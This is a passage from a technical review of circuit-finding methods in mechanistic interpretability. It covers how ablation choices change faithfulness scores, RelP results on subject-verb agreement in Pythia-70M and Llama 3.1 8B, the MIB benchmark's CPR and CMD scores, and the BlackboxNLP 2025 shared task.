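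The test also keeps every MLP running, which makes no difference for the attention-only docstring model but matters for greater-than. When Hsu and colleagues ran the manual heads with all the MLPs, the score was 94% of the full model's, compared with 89% for the original circuit, which leaves out most of the MLPs. The extra head, 6.1, may explain part of the gap. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that, because they kept all the MLPs, their result isn't directly comparable with the original circuit.

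A faithfulness of 1 on greater-than therefore means only that the chosen heads supply what the MLPs need. The small percentages also leave out the MLPs, since 5.5% is the share of heads alone.

### The same circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuits fixed and varied the test. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

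- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which values to put in
- at which token positions
- whether to start from the clean or the corrupted prompt
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

Seven earlier studies, including those that introduced the three manual circuits, each made a different combination of choices.

Wang and colleagues ablated nodes, used the mean, kept each head only at the positions where the circuit needs it, and got 87% for IOI. Other reasonable choices gave quite different scores:

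| Change to the IOI test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of the mean | Lower (statistically clear for nodes, not for edges) |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences to get the mean | Higher |
| Put the repeated name first ("When John and Mary went…") | Higher |
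| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

With edge ablation at the circuit's own token positions, the median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because these settings most closely match what Wang and colleagues claimed. Under node ablation, a head in the circuit can send its output to every later head in the circuit, but under edge ablation it can do so only along the connections that the circuit lists. A score over 100% therefore suggests that some of the connections left out of the circuit reduce the model's performance.

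The last row of the table concerns whether to average before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. The averages are 2.05 and 2, so the circuit keeps 98%. On the individual prompts it keeps 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Scores for single IOI prompts reached tens of thousands of percent because the model's logit difference was close to zero. Scores also varied by up to 50 percentage points within the middle half of the prompts, so extreme cases are not the only problem. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

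The docstring circuit had similar problems. Under edge ablation, it did much better when the ablated edges were given their mean activations than when they were given activations from another prompt. Restricting the circuit to its listed token positions lowered its score, which suggests that its heads also matter at other positions. For a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, the choice of replacement activations decided whether the circuit seemed to work at all. With activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, whereas random guessing would be right a third of the time, because the ablated parts carried a strong signal for the wrong answer.

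These differences arise at least partly because each ablation tests the circuit on a different task. Zero ablation removes the model's tendency to predict a name next, so a circuit that passes has to recreate it, while mean ablation over three-name sentences leaves it in place. Miller and colleagues also showed this with a tiny model whose workings they knew exactly. One edge carried only token positions, which are the same on every prompt. It was essential under zero ablation but unnecessary under resample ablation.

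The curves comparing CD-T with EAP use one combination of testing choices for each task. Miller and colleagues didn't test CD-T, but the changes they saw from testing method alone were large enough to reverse a modest lead. A claim that one method finds a more faithful circuit than another is much stronger if it holds for at least one other ablation value.

### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M

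RelP's ablation tests use a different task, subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". In other sentences, the noun nearest the verb could mislead it. The circuits consist of units much smaller than heads.

Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Their main units were sparse autoencoder features from earlier work by Marks and colleagues. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few patterns from a large set. Researchers hope each pattern, or feature, has a clear meaning.

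The circuits were found using 300 examples and tested on 100 others, with three sentence structures. The metric was the difference between the probabilities of the two verb forms. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. Ablating a few features damaged the model badly, while causing the same damage required ablating hundreds of neurons.

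RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, though RelP used one backward pass and integrated gradients used ten steps. RelP did better on neuron circuits. Autoencoders never rebuild activations perfectly, so tests of feature circuits normally keep the leftover error as an extra node. When Jafari and colleagues removed these errors for attention and MLPs, RelP did better on feature circuits too. Removing the errors for the residual stream severely damaged the model, so the 100 features don't do the task entirely by themselves.

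The test also excluded the first third of each circuit, because early layers respond to particular words and the test sentences may contain words that weren't in the sentences used to find the circuit. That is a reasonable choice, but it means the scores measure how the later parts of the model handle the subject's number, not how the model gets the number from the words.

### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

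In January 2026, Arora and colleagues reported results for the same kind of task in Llama 3.1 8B, a model with more than 100 times as many parameters. They found each circuit on 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others, using mean ablation and measuring the logit difference between the two verb forms. About 200 MLP neurons chosen by RelP gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over four sentence structures. Integrated gradients needed more neurons for the same result, even though it used ten backward passes and RelP used one.

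Differences in what counts as a neuron probably explain part of why a much larger model needs fewer of them than Pythia-70M. An MLP expands its input into a long list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to them, and compresses the result to the size of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues count the numbers in the long list, before compression. They say earlier work used the compressed output, in which each number mixes many numbers from the long list. In Llama, circuits made of the uncompressed numbers were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the compressed ones.

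Changing the unit therefore helped more than changing the method, since that comparison used integrated gradients for both units. RelP then closed most of the remaining gap between neurons and the features of autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. It also improved circuits made of MLP outputs or of the residual stream. It did not improve circuits made of autoencoder features in the residual stream, so its advantage depends on the unit.

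Arora and colleagues also compared RelP and integrated gradients without corrupted prompts. RelP again needed fewer neurons, under both mean and zero ablation. This partly addresses the concern about ablation choice, since the ranking of the two methods stayed the same, but the number of neurons needed can still change with the ablation.

Connections were harder to find than neurons. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which gave up to 500,000 possible edges per example. RelP needed about 100,000 of them to pass 80% faithfulness. That is too many to read, though a circuit with 200 neurons may be small enough. RelP did best when they blocked the gradient through the MLPs in between. Integrated gradients did worse than RelP at every circuit size.

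These neuron circuits leave out the attention heads, much as CD-T's circuits leave out the MLPs. The heads appear to have kept running during the test, since Arora and colleagues evaluated attention outputs as a separate kind of unit. The 200 neurons are therefore enough when the attention layers can still move information between words. In "The secretaries near the cars", the model has to carry the grammatical number of "secretaries" to the last word, "cars", and the neuron circuit doesn't show which heads do that.

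## Comparing methods on larger models and on a known circuit

Hsu and colleagues, Jafari and colleagues, and Arora and colleagues each tested their method with their own prompts, models and form of ablation, so their scores can't be used to rank the methods. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built a shared test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Half of it compares many circuit-finding methods using the same prompts and scoring, and the other half tests methods for locating a single variable inside a model. In the circuit-finding half, they tested EAP, EAP-IG, exact patching, IFR and a method that learns which edges to keep. CD-T does not appear in their tables.

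### Four tasks and four models

IOI is the only task in MIB that earlier sections have covered. In the arithmetic task, the model adds or subtracts two numbers of up to two digits. The multiple-choice task states the answer in the question ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), so it tests only whether the model can pick the matching letter. The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) has the same format but asks real school science questions, in an easy set and a harder "challenge" set. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers know them well, and the other two because hardly anyone had looked for circuits in them.

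The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, which has nearly 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues left out pairs of task and model where the model performs poorly, because a circuit for a task the model can't do would mean little. GPT-2 small gets 92% of IOI prompts right but only 6% of the multiple-choice ones, so it is tested only on IOI. Gemma and Qwen split numbers into single digits, so only Llama is tested on arithmetic. That leaves eleven pairs.

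Every prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual, which serves as the corrupted prompt. For IOI it replaces the second "John" with a third name, for arithmetic it changes the numbers, and for the multiple-choice tasks it changes the letters or the order of the answers. Mueller and colleagues fixed these pairs because they think the counterfactual largely defines the task. They also keep a private test set with names and objects that don't occur in the public data. Researchers upload their circuits or scores, and the benchmark's server evaluates them. The test sets contain 1,000 prompts for IOI but only 50 for the multiple-choice task, so small differences on the latter mean little.

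### Two scores from one curve

MIB scores a method, not a single circuit. The method ranks all the edges, and the evaluation builds ten circuits from the ranking, which keep 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. Everything else gets its activation from the counterfactual prompt. Each circuit has a faithfulness, by the same formula that Hsu and colleagues use, with the logit difference as the metric. Plotting faithfulness *f* against the share of edges *k* gives a curve, and Mueller and colleagues measure two areas on it:

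CPR = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. A method scores well on CPR by finding components that help the model get the right answer. It scores well on CMD by finding all the components that affect the answer, including those that work against the right one, because a circuit that outperforms the model also increases CMD. The evaluation therefore picks edges by their signed scores for CPR and by the absolute value of their scores for CMD.

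Here are two invented curves with only five points:

| Share of edges kept | Faithfulness, method A | Faithfulness, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Joining the points with straight lines, as MIB does, gives method A a CPR of

0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.15 + 0.5 × 1.05 = 0.99

and a CMD of

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.17.

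Method B has a CPR of 0.94 and a CMD of 0.06. Method A does better on CPR but worse on CMD, in both cases because its circuits outperform the full model.

If a curve never rises above 1, its CPR and CMD add up to 1. A curve that stays at zero until the circuit has half the edges, then rises linearly to 1 at the full model, has a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random rankings in MIB get almost exactly these scores, so a random half of a model's edges recovers almost nothing.

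Because *k* is on a linear scale, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges account for only a tenth of each area. In GPT-2 small, 10% is about 3,200 edges, far more than anyone could read. A method whose circuits reproduce none of the model's behavior until they include a fifth of its edges, and all of it from there on, would still get a CMD of 0.15. MIB scores are therefore little help in judging whether a method finds circuits small enough to understand, unless its CMD is very close to zero.

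The leaderboard's "Score" column passes every result through a sigmoid function before averaging, to stop any single column from dominating the average. A perfect CMD of 0 then becomes 0.50 and a random ranking's 0.75 becomes 0.68, so large differences look small.

### What a node costs

To compare circuits of nodes with circuits of edges, Mueller and colleagues count a node as all its outgoing edges. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer feeds 12 MLPs, the output, and the queries, keys and values of 132 later heads, which makes 409 edges. The smallest circuit in MIB is limited to 32 edges, so a single early head would not fit. They therefore score each node's neurons individually, where a neuron is one entry of a head's or MLP's output vector. Each of the 768 entries of that first-layer head's output counts as 409/768, or about half an edge.

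### CMD by task and model

These are the CMD scores on the public test set, where lower is better:

| Task and model | Random | Exact patching | EAP | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations | Neurons, AtP | Neurons, IG | IFR | UGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
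| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.69 | – | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.75 | – |
| IOI, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.83 | – |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | 0.75 | – | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.22 | – |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.62 | – |
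| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.48 | – |
| ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 0.68 | – | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.66 | – |
| ARC easy, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – |
| ARC challenge, Llama 3.1 | 0.74 | – | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.76 | – |

"EAP-IG, inputs" is the usual form of EAP-IG, and "EAP-IG, activations" is the slower variant that blends activations. The two neuron columns show attribution patching on nodes, without and with integrated gradients. UGS (uniform gradient sampling) gives every edge a probability of belonging to the circuit and tunes these probabilities by gradient descent, much as Edge Pruning tunes its switches. The table has gaps because Mueller and colleagues left out any run that took more than a week, which excludes exact patching of the larger models, and because UGS needed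 more memory than an 80 GB GPU has.

The gradient methods that score edges do far better than IFR on every pair. Mueller and colleagues name EAP-IG with blended inputs as the best method overall, but on CMD it barely beats plain EAP, averaging 0.07 against 0.08 over the eleven pairs. The whole difference comes from Qwen on IOI, where EAP-IG scores 0.02 and EAP scores 0.15. On the other ten pairs, EAP is very slightly ahead. EAP-IG's extra passes therefore bring little benefit to someone who cares only about matching the model, though plain EAP risks a much worse score in a case like Qwen.

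Exact patching performs best on IOI in GPT-2 small, but it does badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. It is so slow that they had to run it on fewer examples, and it measures the effect of each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of changing thousands of edges at once. EAP-IG only approximates exact patching, yet its circuits for Qwen are far closer to the model (0.02 against 0.49). The correlations with exact patching scores that Jafari and colleagues report therefore do not guarantee good circuits.

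The choice of replacement values used to find a circuit also has a large effect on the results. Mueller and colleagues ran EAP with each activation's mean in place of its counterfactual value, and with constants tuned to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. On IOI in GPT-2 small, CMD rose from 0.03 with counterfactual values to 0.29 with means and 0.30 with the tuned constants. They expected this because the evaluation uses counterfactual values. A method that starts from means, as CD-T does, would probably be at a similar disadvantage in this test.

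IFR beats random rankings on eight of the eleven pairs, but by more than 0.1 on only four. Its best result is 0.22, on arithmetic in Llama, and on IOI it gets steadily worse as the models get larger.

### CPR and the circuits that beat the model

On CPR, EAP-IG with blended inputs beats EAP on all eleven pairs, often by a wide margin. The table gives averages over those pairs, calculated from the published scores, and results on a model with a known circuit. Exact patching and UGS have no averages because they were run on only three pairs.

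| Method | Average CMD | Average CPR | AUROC on the known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.09 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Neurons, AtP | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Neurons, IG | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| IFR | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| UGS | – | – | 0.74 |

For IOI in Gemma, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20, which means that its circuits, averaged over all sizes, had more than three times the faithfulness of the full model. The method is very good at finding edges that push towards the right name, but it leaves out those that push away from it. Circuits with a CPR above 1 for this reason may be useful for boosting a behaviour, but they are a poor description of how Gemma works.

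Mueller and colleagues say that node-level methods do poorly on both CMD and CPR because each node accounts for so many edges. That holds for CMD, but on CPR the neuron method with integrated gradients has the best score of all on the multiple-choice task in both Gemma (1.71) and Llama (1.87). The parts of those two models that help with the task may be in relatively few neurons.

Scores on the private set are mostly close to those on the public set, so the ranking doesn't depend on particular names or objects. There are exceptions on ARC in Llama, where EAP's CMD rises from 0.11 to 0.20 on the easy questions and IFR's falls from 0.76 to 0.53 on the challenge questions.

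### A model with a known circuit

Faithfulness can't show whether a method found the right edges, and in an ordinary model nobody knows which edges are right. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained a small model, with six layers of four heads, to do IOI using a circuit they had chosen in advance, a simplified version of the one found by hand. They followed the method of InterpBench, an earlier collection of such models. The training swaps activations between prompts and penalises the model if its output doesn't change as the planned circuit predicts, or if components outside the circuit affect the output. They could then score each method's ranking of the edges by ROC AUC, which also penalises a method for missing circuit edges.

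The methods rank differently here. IFR scores 0.71, the same as EAP-IG with blended inputs and close to EAP's 0.73. EAP scores higher with means (0.78) or tuned constants (0.77) than with counterfactual values, the reverse of the CMD results. EAP-IG with blended activations scores highest, at 0.81.

IFR may do well because of how the model was trained. The model was trained only on IOI, so it doesn't need the general language mechanisms that fill IFR's circuits in ordinary models. Training also suppressed the influence of everything outside the planned circuit. The 0.71 result is somewhat encouraging for IFR, but it is little evidence of how well IFR would work on Llama.

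The test is also noisy. Random rankings averaged 0.44 over three tries when they should score about 0.5, so a gap of 0.02 between two methods is not worth interpreting. Exact patching scored 0.28, far below chance. Chance alone seems unlikely to explain this, since the method must have ranked the circuit's edges systematically low. The cause may be a problem with signs, since reversing the ranking would give 0.72, about the same as EAP. Mueller and colleagues offer only the reasons they give for Qwen, the smaller number of examples and the separate treatment of each edge, and neither obviously explains a score worse than guessing.

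### Is a patching test fair to IFR?

Mueller and colleagues call IFR "non-causal" because it never changes anything in the model. IFR scores an edge by how close the sender's output is to the receiver's input, but the receiver may not use most of that input. For example, a head in GPT-2 small compresses its 768-number input to 64 numbers to make a query, so a vector can make up much of the input yet be lost in the compression. IFR would rate that edge highly even though patching it would change nothing.

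MIB can reasonably be criticized for judging IFR by a standard it was not designed to meet. Edges outside the circuit get their values from the counterfactual prompt, so leaving out an edge that carries the same information on both prompts does not affect the result. IFR cannot identify those edges, so some of the edges it selects belong to generic components, which do not improve its score. The version in MIB uses only the ordinary prompts, so it omits the comparison with three-name sentences that Ferrando and Voita use to filter out such components.

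Mueller and colleagues also had to adapt IFR, and the adaptation probably hurts it. Their score for an edge is the sender's share of everything that enters the receiver, so the shares for each receiver add up to 1 and aren't comparable between receivers. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has a single sender, the input, whose share is 1. A head in the last layer has 144 senders with an average share of 0.007. Mueller and colleagues found that taking the top edges worked badly, so they build IFR's circuits by a greedy search from the output. That search still compares shares across receivers, so it will favour edges into early layers. The score is also identical for a sender's edges into a head's query, key and value, because all three read the same stream. IFR therefore tends to include all three edges, whereas EAP can keep one and drop the others.

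The reply to this complaint is that a circuit should predict the effects of interventions. If a set of edges carries out a behaviour, then, among other things, changing the rest of the model should leave that behaviour roughly intact. If it doesn't, the claim about the circuit was wrong or incomplete, even if the edges accurately describe where the vectors came from. Mueller and colleagues consider locating mechanisms and checking them causally a key goal of the field, and they built MIB to reward methods that can do this. For interventions, they prefer counterfactual values to zeros or noise because a component could actually produce those values.

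The reply is strong when someone uses IFR to claim that a circuit is responsible for a task. It has less force when the claim is only that certain heads contributed to a prediction, which is closer to what IFR measures. Even so, generic components can't be the whole explanation for IFR's scores. On IOI in Gemma it has a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, the same as a curve that stays at zero until the circuit contains half the model. If IFR merely mixed generic edges with the important ones, half of all edges should have been room enough for both. In Llama its CPR of 0.09 is below that of a flat curve, so some of its circuits must have preferred the right answer less than the fully patched model did. (IFR's scores are never negative, so both measures use the same circuits and the two areas should add up to at least 1. For Llama on IOI they add up to 0.92, so one of the published figures is probably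 wrong. The private-set figures, 0.11 and 0.89, are consistent.)

MIB does not show how much of the shortfall comes from IFR itself and how much from the adaptation. Testing a version that subtracts the routes on the counterfactual prompts would help separate the two.

### RelP on Llama

Arora and colleagues ran RelP on the MIB tasks for Llama, using MIB's code for EAP and EAP-IG and replacing only the gradient calculation. They report CMD alone, and no other model:

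| Task | RelP | EAP | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| ARC easy | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| ARC challenge | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The RelP paper describes RelP as the best-performing attribution method on MIB, with the best score on three tasks and the second-best on the other two. The paper's table supports little more than a tie with EAP. RelP ties with other methods on IOI and arithmetic, so ARC challenge is its only outright win. On ARC easy, EAP and EAP-IG both score better than RelP. Averaging the rounded scores gives 0.084 for RelP and 0.080 for EAP.

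The comparison also leans slightly towards RelP. Arora and colleagues co-developed RelP, so the test isn't independent. They copied the other methods' scores from Mueller and colleagues instead of rerunning them, averaged their own over three random seeds, and reported only the best RelP variant. They don't say which variant that was or which data they used to choose it. If it was the one built on EAP-IG, it needs several backward passes and loses its speed advantage. It also matters whether the variant held attention weights constant, as their neuron method does.

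RelP's large advantage over attribution patching in Jafari and colleagues' correlations therefore mostly disappears here. EAP already scores close to zero on IOI and arithmetic, which leaves little to improve. Arora and colleagues also didn't run MIB on GPT-2 small, where RelP's gain on MLP outputs was large. Of the models in Jafari and colleagues' correlations, Llama is closest in size to Qwen2-7B, on which RelP did worst.

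### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on interpreting language models, based a competition on MIB's private test set. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods from three teams in the circuit track, none of them a decomposition method. It mentions IFR only as an example of a method the track could evaluate.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods. One version averages the edge scores from EAP and both forms of EAP-IG. Another initializes Edge Pruning with EAP-IG's scores, so that the slower method starts from a good estimate. Their best entry averages all four sets of scores. It had the highest CPR in the competition, with 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, 1.88 on IOI in Qwen and 1.19 on multiple choice in Qwen. They tested only these three pairs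 of model and task.

A team led by Nikankin kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how to pick edges from them. The sign of an edge's score can flip when a different sample of prompts is used, so the team resampled the data many times and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. They then filled a fixed part of the circuit with the most helpful edges and the rest with the edges whose scores were largest in magnitude. They also tried choosing the whole set at once by integer programming. This entry covered nine of the eleven pairs and had especially good CMD scores, such as 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen. It did much worse than EAP-IG on multiple choice in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14.

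Brunello's team scored whole paths from input to output by removing or replacing only the information that travels along each one. On IOI, the method got 0.02 (lower is better) in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen, not much better than a random ranking. Like the exact patching results, this shows that a method can work very well on GPT-2 small and be nearly useless on a model only a few times larger.

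Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner, because the best method depended on the measure. The gains over the baselines are hard to measure. Arad and colleagues label all their scores as private-set results, but the baseline rows match the public-set figures that Mueller and colleagues published. Similarly, the private-set CMD scores that Mondorf and colleagues list for EAP-IG with blended inputs are the ones Mueller and colleagues give for blended activations. Mondorf and colleagues also warn that they couldn't reproduce the public baselines precisely. Many CMD scores fall between 0.01 and 0.04, so mix-ups like these are large enough to change which method ranks first.

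Nobody measured how fast the methods run. Arad and colleagues note that methods with similar scores could have very different runtimes, and ask for a direct comparison of their computing needs. The strongest CPR entry is among the methods that need the most compute, because it requires 1,000 training steps for Edge Pruning in addition to three gradient methods.

Mondorf and colleagues tried including IFR in their average of several methods, which required rescaling the other methods' scores to add up to 1 for each receiver. The results were clearly weaker than EAP-IG alone, so they left IFR out. A second group has therefore found a negative result for IFR, though with the same benchmark and the same kind of score as the first.

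### How CD-T would fare in MIB

MIB accepts scores for nodes, so anyone could submit a ranking from CD-T, but MIB measures circuit size in edges, which would put CD-T at a disadvantage. Hsu and colleagues keep every MLP running. In GPT-2 small, the input and the 12 MLPs have 2,899 outgoing edges, which is 8.9% of the model's edges before any heads are added. The six smallest circuits in MIB, from 0.1% to 5%, would therefore have to be empty. Adding all 26 heads of the hand-found IOI circuit brings the total to about 6,500 edges, or 20%.

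If CD-T's circuits were perfect from 20% upwards and did nothing below that, its CMD would be 0.15, five times EAP's on the same task, even with exactly the right heads. Ranking the MLPs along with the heads, as Seth and colleagues did when they timed CD-T, would reduce this penalty. A proper comparison with EAP would need a version of CD-T that scores edges and a baseline taken from the counterfactual prompt instead of from means.
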